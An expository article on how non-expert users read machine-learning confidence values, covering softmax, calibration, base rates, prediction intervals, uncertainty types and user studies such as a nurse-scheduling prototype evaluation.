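# How non-expert users understand machine-learning confidence values

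## What a confidence value says and what it leaves out

A confidence value is a number that a machine-learning system shows beside an output to indicate how certain that output is. It usually runs from 0 to 1 or appears as a percentage. These systems learn their rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer, so they get some cases wrong, and designers add the confidence value to help people decide which outputs to check. Many of these people, such as nurses, inspectors, police officers and control-room staff, know their own trade well but have no training in machine learning. They may misread the number even when it is reliable.

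Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *ICM*, describe an operator monitoring a dynamic positioning system, which uses thrusters to hold an ocean vessel in one place. A software agent predicts whether the ship will drift and advises him whether he can leave his workstation for other tasks. If he leaves and the ship drifts, the result may be damage or even deaths. Suppose the screen reads "You can leave: 87%" (an invented figure). He could take 87% as the chance that the advice is right, the share of sensor readings that point to a steady ship, the similarity of today's wind and current to those of earlier calm days, or a sign that any drift will be mild, and the number is consistent with all of these. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, also differed over what confidence meant. Some took it to be the chance of a correct answer, some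 thought it showed how far the sources agreed, and a third group believed that the chatbot had already checked what it told them.

### From raw scores to a percentage

Take a neural network that sorts each situation at sea into one of three classes: steady, slight drift, strong drift. For every class the network computes a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. Say the scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. A formula called softmax then turns them into shares of one:

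$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$. The exponentials of the three scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The system reports "steady", the class with the largest share, and typically shows that share, 66%, as its confidence value.

The formula makes every share positive and makes the shares add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but nobody has counted how often the network is right when it shows 66%. Doubling all three raw scores would raise the top share to 86%, and halving them would lower it to 50%, but the answer would be "steady" in both cases. The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 also produce 66%, so the percentage doesn't show whether the scores were all high or all low.

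Training does tie the confidence value to true probabilities to some degree. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the share that the correct class received. With unlimited data, this penalty is lowest when the shares equal the true probabilities, but real training sets are finite. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. In the example above, raising the correct class's share from 0.66 to 0.86 cuts the penalty from 0.42 to 0.15 without producing another right answer. The network then also becomes more confident on new cases, including ones it gets wrong.

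Other kinds of system calculate confidence differently. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the confidence value can be the proportion of trees that vote for the chosen class, as *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains. Van der Waa and colleagues compute theirs from stored past cases, giving more weight to those closer to the present case. The value is the share of the total weight that belongs to cases whose true outcome matches the present output. An operator would be roughly right to read this value as a measure of how much the present case resembles situations that turned out fine.

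Models that produce text can also write a confidence value when a prompt asks for one. *VIALS* (2026) tested how well models that take both images and text interpret visual material from the life sciences. It asked for a self-rating from 1 to 5 after each answer. Where the comparison was reliable, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, so the rating carried some information. But at most 30% of these highly rated answers were right. The test may just be hard, but a reader who took "5 out of 5" to mean "almost certainly correct" would have been badly misled.

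### Numbers that resemble a confidence value

Several other numbers appear on screens in the same format, and the operator's alternative readings correspond to some of them.

A similarity score measures how alike two things are. A score of 0.87 from face-matching software gives the likeness of two photographs on the software's own scale. Because of base rates, the chance that they show the same person also depends on how many lookalikes are in the collection searched.

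A risk score estimates how likely an event is, which differs from how certain the system's answer is. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) notes that very low and very high probabilities both indicate high confidence, while values near 0.5 indicate a lack of it. A heart-disease risk of 3% is therefore a rather confident "no". Severity is separate from both, because a system can be 95% certain of a trivial drift and 40% certain of a disastrous one. Users can easily confuse the three when the screen shows only a number, and most diagnostic AI systems give yes/no results or risk scores without explanation, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026).

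Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs that were right in a past test. It may be a poor guide to the output in front of the operator. If the positioning agent were right 98% of the time in calm weather and 68% of the time in heavy weather, and nine days in ten were calm, its overall accuracy would be 95%. That is slightly too low for calm days and much too high for days of heavy weather. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point about medical tests: a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, not on average. A confidence value is an attempt to estimate the reliability of an individual output.

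Finally, many systems apply a threshold, a cut-off score that triggers an action such as an alert. With a cut-off of 0.80, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 set off the same alert, and 0.79 sets off none. The cut-off reflects somebody's judgement about how bad the possible outcomes are. Kompa and colleagues describe a scheme in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining to answer carries a penalty of α, between 0 and 1. If the confidence value $p$ is a true probability of being right, the average penalty for answering is $1-p$, so the system should decline whenever $1-p$ exceeds α. Setting α at 0.2 gives the cut-off of 0.80. A designer who thinks errors are worse relative to declining will choose a lower α, which raises the cut-off.

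People can read a confidence score correctly and still disagree about whether it is high enough to rely on. Hekler and Buettner remark that one physician may find a score of 0.7 acceptably reliable and another may not. Both could agree that it means seven right answers in ten and differ only in how many errors they will tolerate, and they might reasonably tolerate more in an emergency than before an elective operation. Thresholds also affect which results people see. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a set of design guidelines, recommends generally not showing results when confidence is low, if confidence values correspond to the quality of the results. It also tells designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, which suggests that some designers don't.

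### Calibration

Whether 87% deserves to be read as "right 87 times in 100" is a question of calibration. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Among outputs with the same confidence value, the share that are correct should equal that value. For example, about 80 of 100 outputs at 0.8 should be correct.

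Suppose a system marks 200 outputs "90%" and a later check finds that 150 of them, or 75%, were right. The system is overconfident by 15 percentage points at this level. If the score had been calibrated, about 180 outputs would have been right and about 20 wrong. Those errors would not indicate a fault, but a user who reads 90% as "safe" would still encounter them. With a calibrated score, the number of errors would usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance, far below the actual 50.

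The expected calibration error is a common summary measure. It groups outputs by confidence value, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same system also marked 300 outputs "60%" and 180 were right, the gap in that group is zero and the overall error is 6 points, two fifths of the other group's 15-point gap. That looks modest, but all of the error comes from the outputs that people are most inclined to trust.

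A system that is right three times in four and prints "75%" next to every output is perfectly calibrated, but that number doesn't help users decide which outputs to check. Calibration is also a property of groups of outputs, so no single case can confirm or refute it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled with high confidence, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%. Even a calibrated classifier would be wrong on about one in six outputs at 83% and one in eight at 88%.

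Findings about how well real systems are calibrated have changed more than once. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the day were markedly overconfident, unlike those of a decade before. For a 110-layer network sorting small images into 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 16.53%. They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one fixed number before the softmax step. Engineers choose the number using cases whose answers they already know. For this network, the fix cut the error to 1.26%. Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it changes no answers. Dividing by 2 turns the 66% in the drift example into 50%, but the answer is still "steady". A supplier could thus alter every percentage on the operator's screen in an update without changing any of the advice. An operator who had learnt from months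 of use how often answers marked 85% were right would then have to relearn it.

Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best image models of that time were well calibrated, and that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested a newer generation and found the opposite of the overconfidence reported in 2017. On images like those in their training data, these models were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence values indicated. Temperature scaling again helped on familiar data (for one model the calibration error fell from 0.094 to 0.016), but on heavily corrupted images it could leave calibration worse than no correction. Results differed again on four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than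 its generation. An operator therefore cannot apply one rule of thumb, such as "take ten points off", to every system, and somebody has to check each system on the kind of case it will handle.

### Prediction intervals

Some systems predict a quantity instead of a class, such as how many nurses a ward will need. They usually show uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Charts often show it as a band around the forecast line.

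Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype that forecasts care demand and staff absences on a hospital ward for the next 30 days, with 95% prediction intervals. The researchers constructed these intervals by hand to suit the study's tasks. An information button explains that the dark line is the most likely forecast, that the lighter area covers values "also considered possible", and that a wider area means a more uncertain forecast. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't mention the 95% or tell users that about one true value in twenty should fall outside the band. For one shift on each of 30 days, a planner should expect that to happen once or twice.

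A percentage attached to an interval also works differently from a confidence value. The designer fixes it in advance, for example at 95%, and it stays the same every day. The interval's width shows how uncertain a particular day's forecast is. A reader who assumes that a high percentage means a good forecast can be misled by a 95% interval so wide that the forecast is nearly worthless.

The guarantee behind the percentage is usually an average as well. Kompa and colleagues describe conformal inference, a method that can add intervals to almost any model's predictions. When the model predicts categories, the method gives a set of possible answers, so a set containing both "healthy" and "disease" indicates doubt. The method guarantees that the stated share of intervals or sets contains the truth across all cases, but it cannot in general guarantee that rate for each individual case. Kompa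 and colleagues compare this to the difference between the average five-year survival rate for a cancer and a survival rate calculated for a specific patient.

### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

A system can be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the thing itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information can in principle reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. A person asked whether a fair coin will land heads or tails would give each a 50% chance, and studying more tosses would not help. A person who knows no Swahili would also say 50% if asked whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but could find the answer in a dictionary.

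A single number doesn't show how uncertain a prediction is. Kompa and colleagues resampled a set of patient records 1,000 times, trained a new model on each version, and compared the risks predicted for two heart patients. The average predicted risk was 55% for the first patient and 65% for the second, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. On a screen that shows only "55%" and "65%", the two estimates look equally reliable, although the second depends much more on which records happened to be in the training data.

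The distinction affects what clinicians should do. Hekler and Buettner argue that clinicians have to accept and manage the risk when doubt comes from biological variation, but should gather more data, consult an expert or avoid an automated decision when it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Most clinical systems, they add, merge both kinds of doubt into one score. They also criticise heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the regions of a medical image where confidence is low. The marked regions often reflect limits in the training data, and clinicians may mistake them for medically difficult areas.

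Showing users separate numbers for chance and for lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) may not help, because the theory behind the distinction is unsettled. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a learner that has narrowed things down to two explanations, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means how many explanations remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the second number added almost no information to the first. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither chance nor something that more data of the same sort can remove, though one observation of another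 sort would remove it. For example, ward staff may not be able to learn from ten more years of admission records whether a colleague is ill today, but they can find out with a phone call. For an operator, the useful part of the distinction is probably whether another look, another measurement or another person could settle the matter.

Confidence should ideally be low for inputs unlike anything in the training data, since the training data provides the least information about them, but an ordinary softmax score is not guaranteed to be low there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network produces high confidence for inputs far enough from the training data. At that distance, the network behaves like a simple linear function, so the gaps between its raw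 scores keep growing as inputs get farther away, and softmax converts large gaps into confidence near 100%. For example, multiplying the raw scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by ten raises the highest confidence value from 66% to more than 99.99%.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without bound, which its authors acknowledge rules out image pixels, although they note that high confidence far from the training data can occur with images too. Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images to keep confidence low there, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the prediction as inputs move away from the training data. An operator cannot tell from the percentage whether a supplier has used any such method. For the ship-positioning study, van der Waa and colleagues trained their network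 on a simulator fed with weather from a single buoy in the North Sea. Had they displayed an ordinary softmax score, an operator who saw 87% during a tropical storm could not have told from the score that the weather was unlike the training data.

### Who reads the number, and two ways of overestimating

An operator uses a system's outputs at work and has training in the domain but not in machine learning. The ward managers who tried the staffing prototype and the man at the positioning console are operators. A lay user has neither kind of training. Results from one group may not hold for the other, because an operator can check an output against professional knowledge and a lay user often cannot. Rollwagen and colleagues identify this as a gap in earlier research. The study closest to theirs had 17 lay people work on a hypothetical house-price task.

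Actual understanding is how well a person answers questions about the display that have right and wrong answers. For instance, Rollwagen and colleagues asked on which days the uncertainty in the care forecast was lowest. Perceived understanding is how well a person says they understand the display. The difference between the two is the understanding gap, which researchers measure by comparing test scores with self-ratings. Confidence in one's own decision is different from both kinds of understanding. For example, a planner may feel unsure about a staffing decision because she understands how wide the uncertainty band is.

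A person can overestimate their own understanding of the number, or they can overestimate how certain or accurate the system is. A planner who says the band is perfectly clear and then picks the wrong day makes the first mistake. An operator who treats 87% as a guarantee and leaves his post makes the second. The two can occur together, but neither implies the other. An inspector may admit that she has no idea what the percentage means and still trust the system too much. A user who correctly says that 90% is meant to be nine in ten has not overestimated his understanding, but he will still overestimate the system's accuracy by 15 points, because only 150 of the 200 outputs marked "90%" (75%) were right.

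## Why probabilities are misread: calculation and earlier psychology

A user who knows that 90% is supposed to mean nine in ten can still go wrong if the percentage she sees is the wrong one for her decision. For example, the buyer of a fault detector usually learns what share of faults it catches, but an inspector who hears its alarm needs to know what share of alarms are real, which can be very different.

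### Base rates

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 items and 1% of them, or 100, are defective. A detector catches 90% of the defective items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. An inspector who mistook the 90% detection rate for the chance that a flagged item is defective would overestimate that chance almost sixfold.

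Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line (the vertical bar means "given"):

$$P(\text{defect} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of the items were defective, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and if half the items were defective, 95% would be. The inspector could also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the detector because most of its alarms are false. But a flagged item is still about 15 times as likely to be defective as an item picked at random, and only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged items are defective.

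People find this calculation hard. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, list several reasons from earlier research. The base rate may not be available, so the operator has to estimate it. People may leave it out even when they know it. They may also confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm, since both sound like measures of the alarm's accuracy. In the paper's example, an airport scanner correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, 16% of alarms are for real threats.

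### When the mix of cases changes

A confidence value avoids this problem if it is calibrated for the mix of cases the user sees, because it is then already the chance that the output is right. But developers often build training and test sets with far more of the rare class than occurs in practice, since a system can learn little from a handful of defects.

In a test set where half the items are defective, a score of 0.9 is calibrated if nine of every ten items marked "defective, 0.9" are defective. On a factory line, sound items might outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. If the defective and sound items on the line resemble those in the test set, there will be 99 sound items with that score for every nine defective ones, so only about 8% (9 of 108) of the items marked "defective, 0.9" will be defective.

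In terms of odds, a score of 0.9 is 9 to 1. The test set was evenly split, so the correction multiplies those odds by the odds of a defect on the line:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} = \frac{1}{11}, \quad \text{which is a probability of } \frac{1}{12} \approx 8\%$$

On the same line, an item with a score of 0.99 would have a 50% chance of actually being defective, and the score would need to be about 0.999 for that chance to reach 90%.

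This assumes that only the proportion of defective items has changed. If a new supplier's parts crack in a way the training data never included, the features of defective items have changed too, and the correction no longer works. Where the assumption holds, an engineer who knows both base rates can easily correct the scores. The inspector may know roughly what share of items on her own line are defective, but she is unlikely to know the share in the test set.

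An inspector who reads 0.9 as nine in ten here overestimates how certain the system is, and teaching her what percentages mean would not correct that. She might notice the problem if she sees what happens to flagged items, because eleven in twelve turn out to be sound. She probably won't notice it if the items go to another department and she never hears about them again.

### Which percentage helps people decide

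Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether it helps to tell people how reliable an automated aid is. Du and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted partly because researchers had calculated reliability in different ways, so they compared three kinds of number directly.

The 60 participants, all university students, did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, as if steering a swarm of drones, and they looked for a person in four photographs from the drones. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second. A simulated detector announced "Danger" when it registered a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Participants could act on it without checking, or give up some steering time to look at the photographs. They weren't told that threats appeared in about 30% of trials. Each person did 50 ten-second trials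 with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

One group learnt the detector's overall likelihood of being right. Another learnt its predictive values, the share of alarms that are real and the share of silences when no threat is present. The last group learnt its hit rate, the share of threats that set off the alarm, and its correct-rejection rate, the share of threat-free trials in which it stays silent. Before starting, everyone had to calculate their group's measures correctly from an example, so ignorance of the definitions is unlikely to explain the results.

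| What the group learnt | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Silences accepted without checking (less / more reliable) | Average points per trial, out of 15 (less / more reliable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall likelihood | 74% | 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Predictive values (alarm, silence) | 54%, 92% | 78%, 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 93%, 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

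The less reliable detector shows why the hit and correct-rejection rates were a poor guide for participants. It stayed silent in 26 of its 50 trials, and 24 of those trials (92%) had no threat. The same 24 trials were 69% of the 35 trials without a threat, which is the correct-rejection rate. A participant deciding whether to keep steering needed the 92%, but to calculate it from the rates she was given, she would also have had to guess the base rate of threats. Participants in this group checked the photographs most often and lost points on the steering task as a result.

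The advantage of predictive values was limited, though. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the detector, how accurately they detected threats, or how often they reported a threat without looking when the detector gave an alarm. Some participants said the steering was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs. The group shown the single overall percentage scored about as well as the group shown predictive values, so the experiment is mainly evidence against showing hit and correct-rejection rates.

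Du and colleagues also call reliance "more appropriate" the closer it comes to the predictive value. By this standard, if silence is right 92% of the time, people should accept 92% of silences. This is questionable because someone who can't tell which silences are wrong has no reason to check a random 8% of them. They would do better to check all or none, depending on how much harm a missed threat would do. The points are therefore stronger evidence than the reliance rates.

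A calibrated confidence value is in effect a predictive value for a single output, so these results give some support for showing it instead of a hit rate. But participants saw the same percentages throughout a block of 50 trials, so they never had to interpret values that changed from case to case, such as 87% on one and 62% on the next.

### A percentage of what?

People can misread even a percentage that suits the decision if they don't know what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, describe a psychiatrist who told his patients that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. A statement about a single event, such as "you have a 30%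 chance", leaves out the reference class, which is the set of cases that the percentage refers to.

In 2002 the researchers asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The choices were that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only between a third and a fifth of respondents in the European cities did. The Europeans most often chose 30% of the time, and most often picked the correct answer as the *least* appropriate. On the "time" and "region" readings, it is certain to rain at some point or somewhere. An operator who read "you can leave: 87%" in the same way would think that the ship will hold its place for 87% of the time and is certain to drift for the rest.

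When people answered in their own words, several in Berlin and New York thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and some in Amsterdam took the percentage for the amount of rain. Users can read confidence values in similar ways, as votes or as severity. Reading them as votes is sometimes right, as with a random forest, but a user who is right about one system may then apply the same reading to another where it is wrong.

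Long exposure to rain percentages helped only a little. New York's media had carried them since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s, while the mass media in Milan and Athens did not carry them. The correlation between the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts and choosing the correct reading was only 0.2. Poor explanations may be partly to blame. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 30–70% chance as both "possible" and "in some places". Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always state the reference class. If people learn this little from experience with a familiar percentage, suppliers shouldn't count on operators to learn what a confidence value means through use alone.

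How much people seem to misunderstand also depends on the question. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, and only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. Most were instead wrong about whether the forecast meant rain at a particular place or somewhere in the area. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understood the probability but were confused about the event. Gigerenzer and colleagues agree that people handle the probability well enough, but attribute the problem to the missing reference class. They suggest that the two surveys may differ because Murphy's most popular answers were longer and more carefully worded, or because students differ from the general public. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) again described the area and time readings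 as common, citing the psychologist Susan Joslyn.

The misreading also made little difference to one everyday decision. People were asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those with the correct reading, 54% among those with the time reading, and 51% among those with the region reading. A comprehension test would have clearly distinguished these groups, but a study that recorded only whether they took umbrellas might have found almost no difference between them.

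### Confidence intervals

Researchers also misread percentages, even though they have more statistical training than most operators. A confidence interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that estimates a fixed unknown quantity such as a population's average, whereas a prediction interval is a range for an individual value. The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

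Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. It described a fictitious professor who reports a 95% confidence interval for a mean, running from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents marked six statements about the interval as true or false, and all six were false. First-year students accepted 3.51 of them on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and 59% agreed that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. The first-year students had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, so the researchers' extra years of training seem to have made almost no difference. Hoekstra and colleagues also found no relation between the researchers' performance and their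 self-reported experience with statistics.

The study's design may make these results look somewhat worse than they are. All six statements were false, and there was no "don't know" box. People guessing at random would have accepted three statements on average, and about one in 64 would have rejected all six. At that rate, about seven of the 442 first-year students would have rejected them all, and eight did. The students may therefore have not known the answers, rather than held wrong beliefs. The researchers' answers look less like guesses, since 86% of them accepted one statement and only 38% accepted another.

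Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, raised a different objection, that respondents may have had another legitimate meaning of "probability" in mind, under which some of the statements are acceptable. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* while that comment was still in press. They reexamined the answers from the researchers and master's students. If Miller and Ulrich were right, these respondents should have accepted the first five statements and rejected the sixth, which makes no sense on any reading because it implies that the true mean changes between experiments. Only 5% answered that way, and 63% accepted the sixth statement. Many respondents also contradicted themselves. Anyone who thinks the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 must also think it has at least a 95% probability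 of being above zero, yet only 51% of those who accepted the first claim accepted the second. This is good evidence that respondents were confused, whichever meaning of "probability" they had in mind.

Morey and colleagues trace the difficulty to reference classes. Of all the intervals a common method produces, 95% contain the true value, but wide intervals contain it more often than that and narrow ones less often. A wide interval belongs both to the class of all intervals and to the class of wide ones, so the method's 95% doesn't determine how sure anyone should be that it contains the true value.

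The standard in this survey is too strict for readers of confidence values, however. An operator who takes a calibrated 87% as an 87% chance that the output is right is correct for practical purposes, although the analogous claim about a confidence interval counted as an error. The planner who expects about 95% of true values to fall inside a sound 95% prediction band is also right. The survey is more useful as a warning that people may work with a statistic for years without knowing what it means.

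### Feeling that one understands

Many of the people Gigerenzer and colleagues asked about rain forecasts admitted that they felt they knew what the forecast meant but could not explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this experience the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and psychologists have studied it mostly with machines and natural phenomena.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Across variants of the procedure, people gave themselves lower ratings after trying to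 explain. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate in judging their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts than of mechanisms.

This illusion may apply to confidence values, depending on what people think they are rating. People judge their knowledge of facts fairly well, and it is a fact that "87%" means 87 of 100 such outputs are right. The illusion should be stronger when people rate their understanding of how the system arrived at 87%, because that is a mechanism. Researchers have since looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of machine-learning systems.

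Part of the effect may come from the question itself. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that "How does this work?" is ambiguous, and that people may answer an easier question about how to use something. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone. Similarly, a nurse who says she understands a confidence value may only mean that she knows what to do when it falls below the cut-off, even if she has no idea what the number measures.

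*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. People may therefore rate their understanding lower the second time because a difficult task has made them more cautious, rather than because they have found a particular gap in their knowledge. Asking operators to explain a confidence value might then make them more modest without showing them which part they had wrong.

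Regression to the mean can distort measurements of the understanding gap. Some people who score badly on a test were partly unlucky, so their self-ratings look inflated next to their scores even if they judge themselves fairly. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, this accounts for some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much.

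*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) did use machine-learning output, but self-ratings are its weak point too. It starts from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store a number both exactly and as a gist, a rough meaning such as "good enough". According to this theory, an operator could see 87% and act on "safe". The main analysis covered 38 people who had each tried a system that builds machine-learning models automatically, and 24 of them were experts in subjects such as botany or counter-terrorism. Those who did better on tests of numeracy and careful reasoning reported finding the output easier to understand, but the study did not test whether they had read it correctly.

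### What remains untested

Apart from that small study, the experiments and surveys described here involved no machine-learning system. Du and colleagues gave their detector fixed numbers of hits and false alarms, and the other researchers asked about rain, a professor's experiment and household objects. Their participants did not see a confidence value that changed from case to case alongside an output they could check against their own professional knowledge.

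That knowledge might help or hurt. An inspector who has spent years on the same line may have a good idea of the base rate that Du's students had to guess. A nurse who works with risk scores every day may mistake a confidence value for another risk score.

The calculations show how large an error can be when someone reads the number correctly, but not how many operators make it. The studies also rarely examine the two kinds of overestimation together. The rain and interval surveys tested what people thought a percentage meant, but not how well they believed they had understood it. Rozenblit and Keil asked people about their understanding, but not of percentages. To find out whether operators misread confidence values and whether they notice, researchers have to ask the same people both questions about a display they might use at work.

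## Interviews and observation: what people take the number to mean

### Nurses and shift planners

People who know their work well can still misread a display designed for it. Rollwagen and colleagues tested their staffing forecast with 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who draw up the rosters and rated their experience of this at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The other four were registered nurses, who work to the rosters but had less experience of making them. All 16 wore eye-tracking glasses and said what they were thinking as they worked.

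Each participant used three versions of the forecast, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across versions (a within-subject design). The first version showed only a line. The second added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval and a button that opened a short note on how to read it. The third kept the band and the note and added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The first two versions came in random order, and the third always came last so that nobody would first see the band in that version.

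The questions covered the late shifts on 11 days, and each answer was a list of days. The researchers scored the lists with a measure called F1, which is 1 for a perfect list and 0 for a list without a single right day. Suppose the only right day is Wednesday and a participant names Tuesday and Wednesday. Half of her list is right (a precision of 0.5) and she has found every right day (a recall of 1), so

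$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The average scores were as follows.

| Question | Line only | Band and note | Band, note and last month's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need a change to the roster? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are staff absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
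| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row don't show much about reading charts, because the prototype highlights the days that need action. Participants scored between 0.68 and 0.79 on the next two questions, which are a fairer comparison, and between 0.28 and 0.50 on the questions about uncertainty. They could mostly read the forecast but had trouble with the band around it.

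The averages also hide a split between a minority who apparently knew how to read the band and the rest, who seem to have been reading something else. On the question about the least uncertain care forecast, the last version had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.45. That is about what one would see if four or five people had answered almost perfectly and the other eleven or so had not named a single right day.

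The think-aloud recordings show what that was. Asked about uncertainty, participants frequently looked at the peak or trough of the band instead of its width. One of them picked a day "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there". An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong:

| Late shift | Nurses needed (forecast) | 95% band | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 6 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 1 |
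| Wednesday | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 3 |
| Thursday | 5 | 4 to 6 | 2 |

Wednesday's forecast is the most uncertain and Tuesday's the least. A planner who looks for the highest point of the band will wrongly call Tuesday the most uncertain day, and if she looks for the lowest point, she will wrongly call Wednesday the least uncertain. If she has one spare nurse, she will probably add him on Tuesday, when demand is unlikely to exceed the forecast by more than half a nurse. She will then have nobody in reserve on Wednesday, when demand could exceed the forecast by one and a half nurses.

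The order of the questions may have encouraged this mistake. The researchers list the question about the lowest care demand just before the one about the lowest uncertainty in care demand, and the question about the highest absences just before the one about the highest uncertainty in absences. Someone who has just searched a curve for its lowest point may well do the same again. The scores could therefore overstate how often planners would make this mistake at work.

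Some participants confused the band with the forecast itself. One asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" A planner who makes this mistake might staff for the upper edge of the band every day, as though it were the expected demand.

The note on how to read the band did not prevent these errors. Rollwagen and colleagues report, based on what participants said aloud, that people who had read the note still relied on the peaks and troughs. Both versions with a band included the note, so the scores can't be used to measure how much it helped. The researchers recommend that designers add worked examples.

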